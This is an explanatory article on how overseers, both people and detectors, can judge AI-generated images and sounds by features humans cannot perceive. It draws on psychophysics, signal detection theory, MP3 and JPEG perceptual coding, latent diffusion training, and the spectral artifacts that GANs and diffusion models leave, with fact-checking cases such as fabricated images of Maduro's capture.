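# Overseeing AI outputs with features that people cannot perceive

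## What can people not perceive, and how is that measured?

Generative models are programs that learn from large collections of human-made images, recordings and writing, and produce new ones. People judge the results by looking, listening and reading. Software can also evaluate them using properties that no unaided person perceives, such as a slight regularity in the brightness of neighbouring pixels or a small excess of certain words over thousands of sentences. Psychophysics studies the limits of human perception, and has measured the relation between physical stimuli and perception since the middle of the nineteenth century.

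On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. Pictures of him in custody spread during the hours before there was an official photograph. One showed him coming off an aircraft. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, found it on the account of the Portuguese party Chega, in a post by a Polish member of the European Parliament, and in several online outlets that presented it as real. Fact-checkers ran the file through a Google tool and found SynthID, the watermark that Google's image generators add. (A watermark is a signal put into an output on purpose so that a machine can later recognise it.) The German startup Detesia separately used a detector, a program that estimates whether an output came from a generator, and reported "substantial evidence" that the picture was AI-made.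 Viewers could not see the watermark, which an AFP report carried by The Standard described as "an invisible watermark".

The fact-checkers were acting as overseers. An overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's outputs in order to accept, correct, flag or reward them. Overseers may want to know different things about an output. The watermark is evidence of provenance, which is where a picture came from and how it was made, but not of whether Maduro was in custody. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the fact-checking network of European public broadcasters, reports both that the White House had confirmed the capture and that the pictures of it were fabricated. Whether an output could cause harm is a separate question. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway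 bridge in Lancaster. The rail operator stopped trains until inspectors had looked at the bridge, and 32 services ran late. The operator needed to know whether the bridge was sound, and it could not have learned that by analysing the picture's pixels.

Programs that read invisible evidence also make mistakes. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector. The same mathematics describes the error rates of human viewers and these programs.

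### Thresholds

If someone holds a 100-gram weight and then a 101-gram weight, their answer about which is heavier will be close to guesswork. If the second weight is 110 grams, they will mostly be right. When an experimenter presents many such pairs in random order, the rate of correct answers rises smoothly with the difference in weight, so the choice of threshold is a convention. The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change that people detect at a set rate under stated conditions. That rate is often 50% of trials, but when people must choose between two alternatives, experimenters need a higher rate, such as 75%, because guessing alone scores 50%.

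In the 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist in Leipzig, noticed that the JND grows with whatever it is added to. Weber's law puts this as a ratio:

JND / reference level ≈ constant

If a person can just tell 105 grams from 100, the constant is 5/100, or 0.05. At 200 grams the same person needs a 10-gram difference and will usually miss a 5-gram one. The same applies to light, so an error of fixed size in a picture can be visible in a dim area but not in a bright one. The law is an approximation that fails near the faintest levels people can sense, and for vision it starts to fail at twilight.

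Whether people can see a pattern depends on its size as well as its contrast. To measure contrast sensitivity, an experimenter shows a pattern of light and dark stripes and lowers the contrast until the viewer can no longer see them. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold contrast, so a viewer who needs 0.5% contrast has a sensitivity of 200. Repeating this with wider and narrower stripes gives a curve of sensitivity against stripe width. Width is measured in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of stripes that fit into one degree of the visual field, which is about a centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away. *Beauty and the beholder* gives the average peak as about 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks from 2 to 6 and a sharp drop for finer stripes. *The Biophysics of Visual Edge Detection* points out that the curve ends at the limit of acuity. Stripes finer than that are invisible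 at any contrast. A faint pattern that is easy to see at a medium scale can therefore be invisible at a finer scale, even with the same contrast.

People are poor judges of their own sensitivity curve. The Campbell-Robson chart, a popular textbook figure, shows stripes that get finer from left to right and fainter from bottom to top. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) had 170 adults and children mark the edge where the stripes seem to vanish, then measured their sensitivity properly. The marked edge did not match the measured curve, although readers have long supposed that they are the same.

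Thresholds also depend on what else is present. A listener in a quiet room might just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 decibels, but with a vacuum cleaner running, the scratching might have to reach 26 decibels. This effect is called masking, in which a stronger signal hides a weaker one near it in frequency, time or space. Here it raises the threshold by 16 decibels, which is about 40 times the sound power. Another listener might need 30 decibels to hear the scratching over the vacuum cleaner. Masking happens partly because the inner ear sorts sound into frequency bands, and two sounds in the same band come through as one. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz readily hides a quieter one at 1,100 hertz. A sudden loud sound also hides quieter sounds that come within roughly a tenth of a second after it or a fiftieth of a second before it. Sound formats such as MP3 use masking to save space. Masking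 also occurs in pictures, where grain that would be visible in a clear sky disappears in gravel.

### Telling sensitivity from bias

Asking people whether they can see something is a poor way to measure what they can perceive. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested judgements of very slight differences in weight and concluded that no threshold exists below which a difference goes wholly undetected. Sensations too weak for people to be aware of still influenced their answers. Also, a cautious person and a bold one can have the same sensation and report different things.

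Signal detection theory separates how well observers can tell things apart from how inclined they are to give a particular answer. When an observer sorts real pictures from generated ones, the amount of evidence that a picture is generated varies from picture to picture. The theory models this evidence as one bell curve for real pictures and a second, equally wide curve for generated pictures, somewhat further to the right. The observer answers "generated" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. A generated picture that passes it is a hit, and a real picture that passes it is a false alarm.

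Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(40%) is about −0.25. An observer who flags 60% of generated pictures and 40% of real ones has a d' of 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5, which is weak because the two curves mostly overlap. The criterion c measures the position of the cut-off and is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is 0 for this observer. A positive c means the observer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "generated".

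A second observer has the same eyesight as this one but is more reluctant to answer "fake", and a third answers "real" every time without looking.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Accuracy if half the pictures are generated | Accuracy if 5% are generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Leans towards "real" | 20% | 9% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 56% | 87% |
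| Always says "real" | 0% | 0% | none | no finite value | 50% | 95% |

When few of the pictures in a feed are generated, an observer who cannot tell them from real ones can get the highest accuracy by calling every picture real. Accuracy depends on the observer's sensitivity, the observer's bias and the mix of pictures in the test, so reporting it alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The same problem applies to machines. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model got 98.5% of real photographs right but caught only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o, while another caught every generated portrait but called 22.7% of the real ones generated.

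Asking people about their bias does not work either. In one group tested for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 89% said they were more inclined to call a picture AI-generated when they could not decide. But the group recognised just under 40% of the generated pictures and scored almost 60% overall, so they must have leaned towards answering "real".

### Four ways to miss something

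Some features lie below the sensory threshold. A change in brightness may be smaller than the just-noticeable difference (JND), stripes may be too fine for the eye to resolve, or a louder sound close to a tone in frequency or time may mask it. Closer attention helps little in these cases, so the overseer needs an instrument.

Other features become perceptible when amplified. A faint pattern in a clear sky is invisible on an ordinary screen but obvious once software multiplies the contrast by twenty, and a person can then judge it. This case differs from the previous one because a tool can separate the feature from its surroundings. Turning up the volume doesn't make the cat easier to hear, because the vacuum cleaner gets louder by just as much. Amplification also reveals marks left by cameras and file compression, so a viewer who has never seen an amplified real photograph can't tell which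 marks matter.

Some patterns exist only across many items. Suppose a generator favours some word or shade so slightly that one item gives a d' of 0.1. An unbiased observer judging a balanced set would be right 52% of the time, which nobody would notice. Over n independent items from the same source, however, d' grows with the square root of n, so 400 items give 0.1 × 20 = 2, and a program that pools them is right about 84% of the time. A trace, meaning a measurable regularity that making or processing an output leaves in it, can therefore be strong evidence about a source even if it is almost worthless for any single item. People who review outputs one at a time and forget most of them cannot pool this evidence in their heads, even when every item is in plain view.

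Finally, people can miss a visible feature because they have not learned to look for it. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, showed 32 US government analysts a mix of real and generated pictures, gave them a 30-minute lesson with marked-up examples, and tested them on a fresh set. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 with no significant shift in the criterion, so the analysts had not merely become more inclined to call pictures fake. Most of the gain came from real photographs that they stopped calling fake. The gain was by far the largest for portraits, perhaps because the analysts had been checking hands and fingers, which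 close-up portraits seldom show, and now knew to check skin texture as well. The study is small, but it strongly suggests that the analysts' performance before the lesson was not limited by their eyesight.

An invisible feature is a property that a machine can measure but an unaided person cannot perceive. A levitating chair is not one, because people can see it. The distinction matters because people can check a machine's measurement of a feature they can learn to perceive with training, but when a feature is truly invisible, they have to trust the instrument or test it some other way.

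### Which person, which screen, how long

A feature is called "imperceptible" when a particular group of observers, using a particular display for a limited time, did not detect it. Other observers might detect it, and so might the same observers with a different display or more time.

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) slid a screen on rails towards and away from 18 observers to measure the finest detail they could see. The average limit for black-and-white detail was 94 pixels per degree, with individual values as high as 120, compared with the 60 or so that display makers have long assumed. For yellow-violet patterns the average was 53. These figures are for the centre of gaze. Ten degrees to the side, the black-and-white limit fell by a factor of 2.3 and the colour limits by almost 5. Whether people can see a detail on a screen also depends on viewing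 distance. A recent tablet's screen has about 65 pixels per degree at 35 centimetres, coarse enough for a typical observer in the study to see pixel-level detail. At 70 centimetres it has about 130, too fine for any of them. Results also vary with age. Among the adults whom Kim and colleagues used for comparison, accuracy on portraits fell from about 88% for those in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties.

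Extra viewing time helps most with flaws that are visible but take some finding. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, randomly varied how long each picture stayed on screen. People recognised 72% of generated pictures in one second, 77% in five, 80% in ten and 82% in twenty. For one picture, the rate rose from 27% to 70%. Extra time helped more with objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings, than with odd anatomy or waxy skin. This makes sense, since a viewer has to find the strings and think about them. The pictures date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about newer generators.

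People's accuracy also depends on which copy of a picture they see. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, it dropped after pictures had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. Programs face a similar problem. One of the Maduro pictures that EBU examined circulated as what looked like a photograph of a television screen, which made it harder to test. The fact-checkers found the watermark in a clearer copy, but only in small areas of it.

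## Why do generative models match what people notice and neglect the rest?

Engineers were using the limits of perception to make files easier to store and send long before anyone built an image generator. Their method, called perceptual coding, compresses a file by discarding or coarsening what people are unlikely to notice. MP3 sound files and JPEG pictures both depend on it. Many of today's generators make a similar saving while they create pictures and video, and much of their training gives no weight to differences that the person or program judging the output doesn't detect.

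### Rounding under the masking threshold

A CD stores 44,100 16-bit numbers per second for each channel. An MP3 encoder takes a short stretch of them, splits the sound into 576 narrow frequency bands, and rounds the values in each band to multiples of some step. Rounded values take fewer bits, but the rounding errors add noise, and a bigger step adds more. The encoder therefore has to estimate how much noise each part of the spectrum can hold before a listener hears it.

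That estimate comes from a model of hearing. *A Tutorial on MPEG/Audio Compression* (Pan, 1995) describes the calculation. The encoder computes the spectrum of the stretch and groups the frequencies into the ear's own bands, which are less than 100 hertz wide for the deepest sounds and more than 4,000 for the highest. It separates tone-like parts of the sound from noise-like ones, because the two mask differently, and spreads the masking effect of each part over neighbouring frequencies. It then sets a masking threshold for each band, the level below which added noise should be inaudible, and never sets it lower than the level of the faintest sound people can hear in silence.

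Suppose the music in one band is at 60 decibels and the masking threshold there is 40. The rounding noise then only has to be 20 decibels weaker than the music. Each extra bit lowers the noise by about 6 decibels, so three or four bits per value are enough instead of 16.

The file also has a size limit. Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC Explained* describes the usual way to meet both demands, which is to run one loop inside another. The inner loop rounds more and more coarsely until the data fit the size limit. The outer loop then checks the noise in each band against that band's threshold, rounds more finely wherever the noise is too strong, and runs the inner loop again. The search stops once the noise is under the threshold in every band. If the size limit is too tight for that, the search could go on forever, so encoders have rules for stopping it, and some of the noise may then be audible.

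Pan reports that in tests for the MPEG audio standard, which includes MP3, expert listeners could not reliably tell original clips from copies compressed six to one, even though the clips were hard to compress.

*Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (Johnston, 1988) measures perceptual entropy, the number of bits per sample needed to store a sound with its rounding noise just under the masking threshold, where listeners cannot hear it. In Johnston's coder, a component whose peak is ten steps high needs 21 levels (ten up, ten down and zero), or log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. A component less than half a step high rounds to zero and needs no bits. Across a collection that ran from baroque organ to heavy metal, perceptual entropy never exceeded 2.23 bits per sample, compared with the 16 used on a CD. The other 14 bits include redundancy as well as inaudible sound. For telephone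 speech, Johnston's *Estimation of perceptual entropy using noise masking criteria* (1988) gives an average of 1.4 bits.

Johnston then played 43 listeners pairs of two-second clips, one of them coded at 4 bits per sample, and asked which was the original. They chose correctly 47% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Many complained that the clips all sounded the same. A few were sure they had found differences, but their answers were random too. The same listeners could hear noise when nothing masked it. In a few trials, Johnston added plain noise to an organ recording at about a thousandth of the music's amplitude, and they picked the clean version 87% of the time. The coder's noise went unheard because louder sound masked it, even when the signal-to-noise ratio was what Johnston called "remarkably low".

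JPEG does something similar with pictures. The encoder separates brightness from colour and often keeps only one colour value for every two pixels across. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from an even tone to fine checks. Then it divides the strength of each pattern by a step from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. Each step should equal the just-noticeable difference for its pattern, so that the picture is compressed as far as possible without visible damage.

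CCITT's *Examples and guidelines* (1992), an annex to the JPEG standard, gives sample tables of rounding steps based on what viewers can see. The steps for brightness go from 10 for a coarse pattern to 121 for a fine one. For colour, 51 of the 64 steps are 99. A pattern with a strength of 40 is unchanged by a step of 10, but with a step of 99 it rounds to 0 and disappears. The eye resolves colour less finely than brightness, as Ashraf and colleagues found with their sliding screen, so colour can be rounded more coarsely.

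### What rounding destroys and what it leaves behind

Rounding maps many values to one. With a step of 99, every strength from −49 to 49 becomes 0, and no program can recover the original value from that 0. When an encoder discards detail because people are unlikely to see it, that detail is unavailable to machines too. Software can fill in plausible detail, but this is a guess and can't serve as evidence of what was in the scene.

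The rounding is easy to detect. When a program decodes the file, it multiplies each whole number by its step, so the strengths of a pattern cluster at multiples of that step, such as 0, 99 and 198, with gaps in between. A picture straight from a camera's sensor has no such gaps. Watson notes in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that the user supplies the table of steps and the file carries it, so the file itself shows where the gaps should be. MP3 leaves comparable marks, such as long runs of zeros at high frequencies.

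Nobody sees or hears these marks at ordinary settings. They are harmless and show only that someone compressed the file. Genuine photographs contain enormous numbers of them, so a detector that treated them as signs of a generator would be wrong most of the time.

### Generators that make the same saving

A diffusion model is a program trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing some of it in each of 25 to 1,000 steps. Early versions did this on every pixel, which was slow. Training the strongest ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and producing 50,000 pictures took about five days. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues argued in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that most of this effort was wasted, because most bits of a digital image encode "imperceptible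 details".

Their remedy has two stages. First they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture and a decoder rebuilds it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each. This grid is the latent representation, z. It has to keep whatever the decoder needs for a rebuilt picture that looks the same as the original, and it can drop the rest. Then they train the diffusion model on these grids alone, with the loss

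L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

where ε is the noise that the trainer added, z_t is the grid after t steps of added noise, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. Pixels appear nowhere in this formula. When the model generates a picture, it composes a grid, and the decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

An MP3 decoder plays back a coarser version of a real recording. When a latent diffusion model generates a picture, there is no original, so its decoder has to fill in details such as hair, grain and foliage from what it learned in training. Every generated picture passes through the same decoder, so any regular pattern the decoder introduces appears in all of them. Researchers have since measured this effect.

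The same has happened with video. *Generative Latent Video Compression* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that realistic fine detail takes up a large share of a video's bits but contributes little to measured fidelity. The paper's compression system handles that detail with an autoencoder from the Wan video generator, which reduces 768 numbers (four frames of 8 by 8 pixels in three colours) to 16. If someone stores a genuine recording this way, its fine detail will come from a generator's decoder, and a detector that relies on marks of that decoder could well flag the recording as AI-generated.

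Generative models neglect fine detail to save capacity, not because they have to. Some learn by maximum likelihood, which penalises every wrong probability, whether or not people would notice the error. Rombach and colleagues object to this because such models spend so much capacity on details nobody sees. Even diffusion models that work on pixels usually produce the best-looking results when the training loss gives less weight to imperceptible detail. Language models also begin with likelihood training, but developers commonly tune them afterwards with people's ratings and exclude the least likely words when the models generate text.

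### Losses that register only some differences

The autoencoder's own training explains part of what it keeps. The obvious loss compares two pictures pixel by pixel, but that gives blurry results, for reasons that come up below. Developers add a perceptual loss, which compares the pictures after a recognition network has processed them:

Δ(x, x̂) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x̂)‖²

Here x is the original picture, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and ψ is the first few layers of a network trained for some other task, such as naming objects. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, note that ψ often maps different pictures to the same values. The loss between two such pictures is zero, so training does not penalize a copy that differs from the original only in ways that ψ removes.

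This loss uses a network as a rough stand-in for a human observer. Guo and colleagues found that, by one automated measure of visual similarity, their system needed 94.7% less data than the best earlier one for the same quality. When people judged the quality, the saving was closer to half. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the larger figure reflects a mismatch between such measures and human judgement.

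Rombach and colleagues also use an adversarial loss. A second network learns to distinguish patches of real pictures from patches of rebuilt ones, and the autoencoder's loss rises whenever that network succeeds. This is the strongest objection to the idea that generators match only what people notice, because the second network isn't limited to what people can see. It can penalise a faint regularity that no viewer would find, and a powerful enough network would leave nothing for a detector to use. But in practice these networks have limited capacity, and one that scores each patch separately cannot penalise a pattern that shows up only when distant patches are compared.

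Human ratings have a similar limit. If two outputs look identical to every rater, they receive the same average score, so training on the scores does not favor either one.

### The best that any observer can do

How much evidence all this leaves depends on how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P(x) be the probability that a real source produces item x, and Q(x) the probability that the generator does. The total variation distance between them runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same item:

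TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose half the items in a test are real and half generated. The best possible judge assigns each item to whichever source is likelier to produce it and is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference. Added up over all items, the averages come to 1 and the half-differences come to TV, so

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

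This is a ceiling. A real detector has to estimate P and Q from examples and will usually fall short of it.

Now take an overseer who perceives only part of each item. Write h(x) for that part, and h(P) and h(Q) for the distributions of what the overseer perceives. Then

TV(h(P), h(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

An overseer who sees all of x can use any rule for judging from h(x) by ignoring the rest of x. So the best possible overseer who sees only h(x) can never outperform the best one who sees all of x. The two perform equally well only if h never gives the same value to an item that points towards "real" and an item that points towards "generated".

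In a toy example of this gap, every item has a visible bit and a hidden bit, independent of each other. The visible bit has the same distribution in real and generated items, but the hidden bit is 1 in half of the real items and 80% of the generated ones. People see only the visible bit, so for them TV is 0 and they score 50%. For a machine that measures the hidden bit, TV is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and its best score is 65%. It achieves this by labeling an item "generated" whenever the hidden bit is 1, which catches 80% of the generated items but also flags half of the real ones.

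With twenty independent hidden bits from the same source, the best rule is to answer "generated" when 14 or more of them are 1. This rule catches 91% of generated sets and wrongly flags 6% of real ones, for an accuracy of about 93%. People still score 50% however many bits there are, because combining weak impressions can improve their accuracy, but hidden bits leave no impression at all.

The toy case also explains why the hidden bit would be wrong. If training penalises only differences in the visible bit, a generator whose hidden bit is 1 in 80% of items gets the same loss as one with any other percentage, including the correct one. Unless something else in training pushes the generator towards the correct percentage, it would match it only by luck, and a real picture has a great many hidden bits to get right.

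### Realism against accuracy

People want software that restores or compresses pictures to produce results that are close to the original and look real. Blau and Michaeli proved that these two goals conflict.

If a file has lost a pixel that was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. But 0.5 is grey, and the original pixel was never grey. Training on pixel error alone produces blur for the same reason, because the output with the lowest average error is an average of sharp pictures, which is not itself sharp. If the software instead picks black or white at random with equal probability, its output looks exactly like original pixels, but its average squared error doubles to 0.5.

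Using a different measure of error does not get around this. If a guess counts only when it is exactly right, the best policy is to pick the likeliest value. In an example from Blau and Michaeli, the original is −1, 0 or 1 and arrives with noise added. If 40% of the originals are −1, 20% are 0 and 40% are 1, then 0 is never the likeliest value, so it never appears in the output.

Their general result concerns the smallest distance that any method can achieve between the distributions of real and restored pictures when its average error is at most D. That distance never falls as D shrinks, whichever measure of error is used. For most measures of distance, the curve of distance against D is steepest where the error is smallest and flattest where realism is nearly perfect. A method that is already very accurate or very realistic must therefore give up a lot of the other quality to improve a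 little further. For squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the smallest achievable error, as in the coin toss. When they compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold, none combined the best accuracy with the best realism. The most realistic programs had squared errors nearly twice those of the most accurate.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added file size to the bargain:

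R(D, δ) = the smallest I(X; X̂) with average error at most D and distance between distributions at most δ

The mutual information I(X; X̂) measures, in bits, how much the output X̂ reveals about the original X. Suppose the original is a long string of symbols, 10% ones and 90% zeros. A decoder that receives no bits makes the fewest errors by always printing 0, which is wrong 10% of the time and produces no ones. If it instead prints a 1 at random 10% of the time, the output has the right proportion of ones but is wrong 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Getting the right proportion with only 10% errors takes about 0.09 bits per symbol.

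The conflict is strongest for small files. When a heavily compressed picture has crisp texture, the decoder has invented much of it, and a number plate or facial expression that a viewer reads in the picture may be invented too. Blau and Michaeli mention medical imaging as a field where accuracy may have to come first.

Both papers call the distance between distributions "perceptual quality", and the name can mislead. It comes from experiments in which people try to tell real pictures from processed ones, but the formula describes the best possible judge rather than a human. A perfect score requires Q to equal P. TV would then be 0, and no observer with any instrument could beat a coin toss. Fooling human viewers requires much less, only that h(Q) equal h(P). The generator in the toy case meets this condition exactly, yet a machine can still tell its output from real data with 93% accuracy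 on twenty bits. A developer who reports excellent perceptual quality based on a user study has therefore not shown whether a detector could easily recognise the output. Blau and Michaeli leave open which distance fits human perception best.

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that Blau and Michaeli assumed the distance term rather than deriving it. In the classical theory of compression, the decoder's goal is to recover the original, which does not require whole distributions to match. They propose a different goal, in which the decoder may return any of a set of acceptable equivalents of the original, and show that a distance between distributions then follows mathematically.

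The criticism is fair, but the theorems still hold because they apply to nearly any distance, and the accuracy formula does not depend on which distance is called perceptual. The proposal also mostly shifts the assumption elsewhere, since someone still has to decide which pictures count as equivalent. If pictures are equivalent when people cannot tell them apart, the set of equivalent pictures contains every picture with the same h(x), and the decoder can return one that a machine would recognise at once.

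## What do generated images and sounds carry that people miss?

The hidden bits in the toy example have real counterparts, many of them in the finest detail of a picture. Researchers usually look for these in the picture's frequency spectrum, where patterns too faint to see in the pixels can stand out.

### The spectrum of a picture

Any picture is exactly the sum of patterns of light and dark stripes with the right widths, directions and strengths. The picture's spectrum lists the strength of each pattern. A frequency of 1/100 means one pair of stripes per hundred pixels, and the highest frequency is 1/2, where light and dark pixels alternate. A clear sky needs mostly wide stripes because its brightness changes slowly, while a sharp edge needs narrow ones as well.

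Photographs have remarkably regular spectra. On average, the power at frequency f follows

power ≈ constant / f²

so stripes half as wide have about a quarter of the power. A generator can depart from this rule by producing narrow peaks at particular frequencies, or by putting too much or too little power into a whole range of them.

A peak may be far too faint to see in any one picture. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues looked for peaks with a method investigators already used to match photographs to cameras. They used a filter to estimate the scene in each picture, then subtracted that estimate, leaving mostly grain. Averaging these remainders over 1,000 pictures shrinks the random grain by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, while any pattern all the pictures share keeps its full strength.

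### Why enlarging a picture leaves copies

Most early studies of these patterns examined generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to recognise its output. A GAN typically starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages, doubling the width and height each time. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) showed that the two most common ways of doubling are both equivalent to inserting a zero after every value, then smoothing the result so that neighbouring values fill the gaps.

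The effect is easiest to follow in a single row of pixels. The brightness values 10, 12, 10 and 8 are an average plus one gentle wave. Their spectrum has strengths 40, 4, 0 and 4 for waves with 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles across the row. (The last value mirrors the second, as it does for any row of real numbers.) Inserting a zero after each value gives 10, 0, 12, 0, 10, 0, 8, 0, and the spectrum becomes 40, 4, 0, 4, 40, 4, 0, 4, which is the original spectrum repeated twice.

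This happens with any row. If x(n) are the N original values and X(k) is their spectrum, the spectrum of the longer row is

X′(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πi·k·2n/2N) = X(k)

and raising k by N multiplies each term by e^(−2πi·n), which is 1. In the example, a wave with k cycles and one with k + 4 cycles differ only at the inserted positions, where the zeros contribute nothing, so both match the row equally well.

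Smoothing has to remove the copy without blurring the picture, but it can't do both perfectly. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) trained three versions of the GAN StyleGAN that differed only in their smoothing. They tested how often a simple linear rule could tell each version's bedroom pictures from real ones by their spectra. The table shows their results alongside the effect of the same smoothing on the four-value row. A perfect enlargement would have a wave of strength 8 and no copy.

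| Smoothing | Enlarged row | Wave | Copy at 3 cycles | Accuracy of the linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat each value | 10, 10, 12, 12, 10, 10, 8, 8 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 98.2% |
| Repeat, then average with weights 1, 2, 1 | 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 11.5, 10.5, 9.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 86.0% |
| Repeat, then average with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 9.5, 10.5, 11.25, 11.25, 10.5, 9.5, 8.75, 8.75 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 84.2% |

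Heavier smoothing nearly removes the copy from the toy row, but it also weakens the wave that belongs there. A real generator doubles its grid many times and has learned layers in between, so traces survive even the heaviest smoothing. A small neural network still recognised the pictures from all three versions without error.

In two dimensions, the copies form a grid of bright spots in the spectrum. The face generator that Zhang and colleagues examined doubles the image's resolution twice near the end, and its spots lie a quarter and three quarters of the way across the spectrum. Some early generators learned their own smoothing weights, which were not guaranteed to smooth, and their pictures sometimes had a visible chequerboard texture. Developers switched to fixed smoothing, which removed the visible texture, but Frank and colleagues found that the grid of spots remained in the spectrum.

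### The first detectors

Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 dog pictures from each of four GANs and often found a grid pattern. They also tested a linear rule for telling real faces from StyleGAN faces, which was right 75.8% of the time using pixels and 100% using the spectrum. The spectrum contains no information that the pixels lack, so the best possible accuracy is the same for both, but it arranges the evidence so that a very simple program can use it. People who had to pick the real face from a pair reportedly peaked at about 75%.

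*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes parallel work by Durall and colleagues, who also blamed the enlarging steps and built a detector that uses a spectrum averaged down to one dimension. Frank and colleagues tried to train a GAN to produce correct spectra, but the extra training signal either had no effect or made the training collapse. These failures show that removing every trace was difficult, at least in 2020, which bears on the objection that adversarial training could do so in principle.

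In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on pictures from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on ten others. The detector was scored on how well it ranked generated pictures above real ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. It scored 99.6 on StyleGAN and 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which came out after they wrote the paper, but only 70.5 on a program that sharpens small photographs. ProGAN's spectrum has few visible peaks, so the detector must have learned something else as well. It still recognised ProGAN pictures perfectly after blurring and compression, which suggests that the traces were not confined to the finest detail.

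Wang and colleagues then sorted each generator's pictures by how fake the detector rated them. For most generators, the order had little to do with how good the pictures looked, which makes sense if the detector relied mainly on properties that viewers don't notice.

### Diffusion models leave different traces

No single mark appears in every AI generator's output. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues applied their averaging method to diffusion models and found strong peaks for GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, but much weaker ones for DALL-E 2 and for ADM, which works on pixels rather than on a latent grid. A detector trained on Latent Diffusion recognised Stable Diffusion's pictures almost perfectly, even after resizing and compression, but with its standard cut-off it did no better than guessing on DALL-E 2's.

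The positions of the peaks suggest that they come from the decoder enlarging the latent grid. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) compared three similar latent diffusion models. Two had decoders that enlarge the grid by a factor of 4, and their peaks were at multiples of 1/4. The third model's decoder enlarges it by a factor of 8, and its peaks were at multiples of 1/8.

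JPEG's blocks are also 8 pixels wide, so a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels can come from ordinary compression. Some of the models had learned to reproduce the JPEG grid because their training photographs all contained it. Strong compression after generation can also hide a generator's own pattern completely.

The same paper also found that real photographs followed the power law almost perfectly, while most generated pictures departed from it at medium and high frequencies, even when compared with the photographs used to train the generator. Generators reproduced diagonal detail especially poorly. The exception was a well-known collection of face photographs, which some generated pictures matched closely. Resizing had already altered the fine detail in those photographs, so a trace can seem to be missing because the real pictures in the test are themselves heavily processed.

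Images from different generators differ enough for software to tell them apart. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) identified with 99.17% accuracy which of 12 generators had made a picture of a face.

### Why an autoencoder loses camera noise

Every photograph contains noise that viewers hardly notice. Light arrives unevenly, and each pixel of a sensor responds slightly differently from its neighbours, in a fixed pattern that can identify the camera. A latent diffusion model's autoencoder, however, compresses the 786,432 numbers of a 512-by-512 picture into as few as 16,384, which leaves little room for detail that doesn't help to rebuild the scene.

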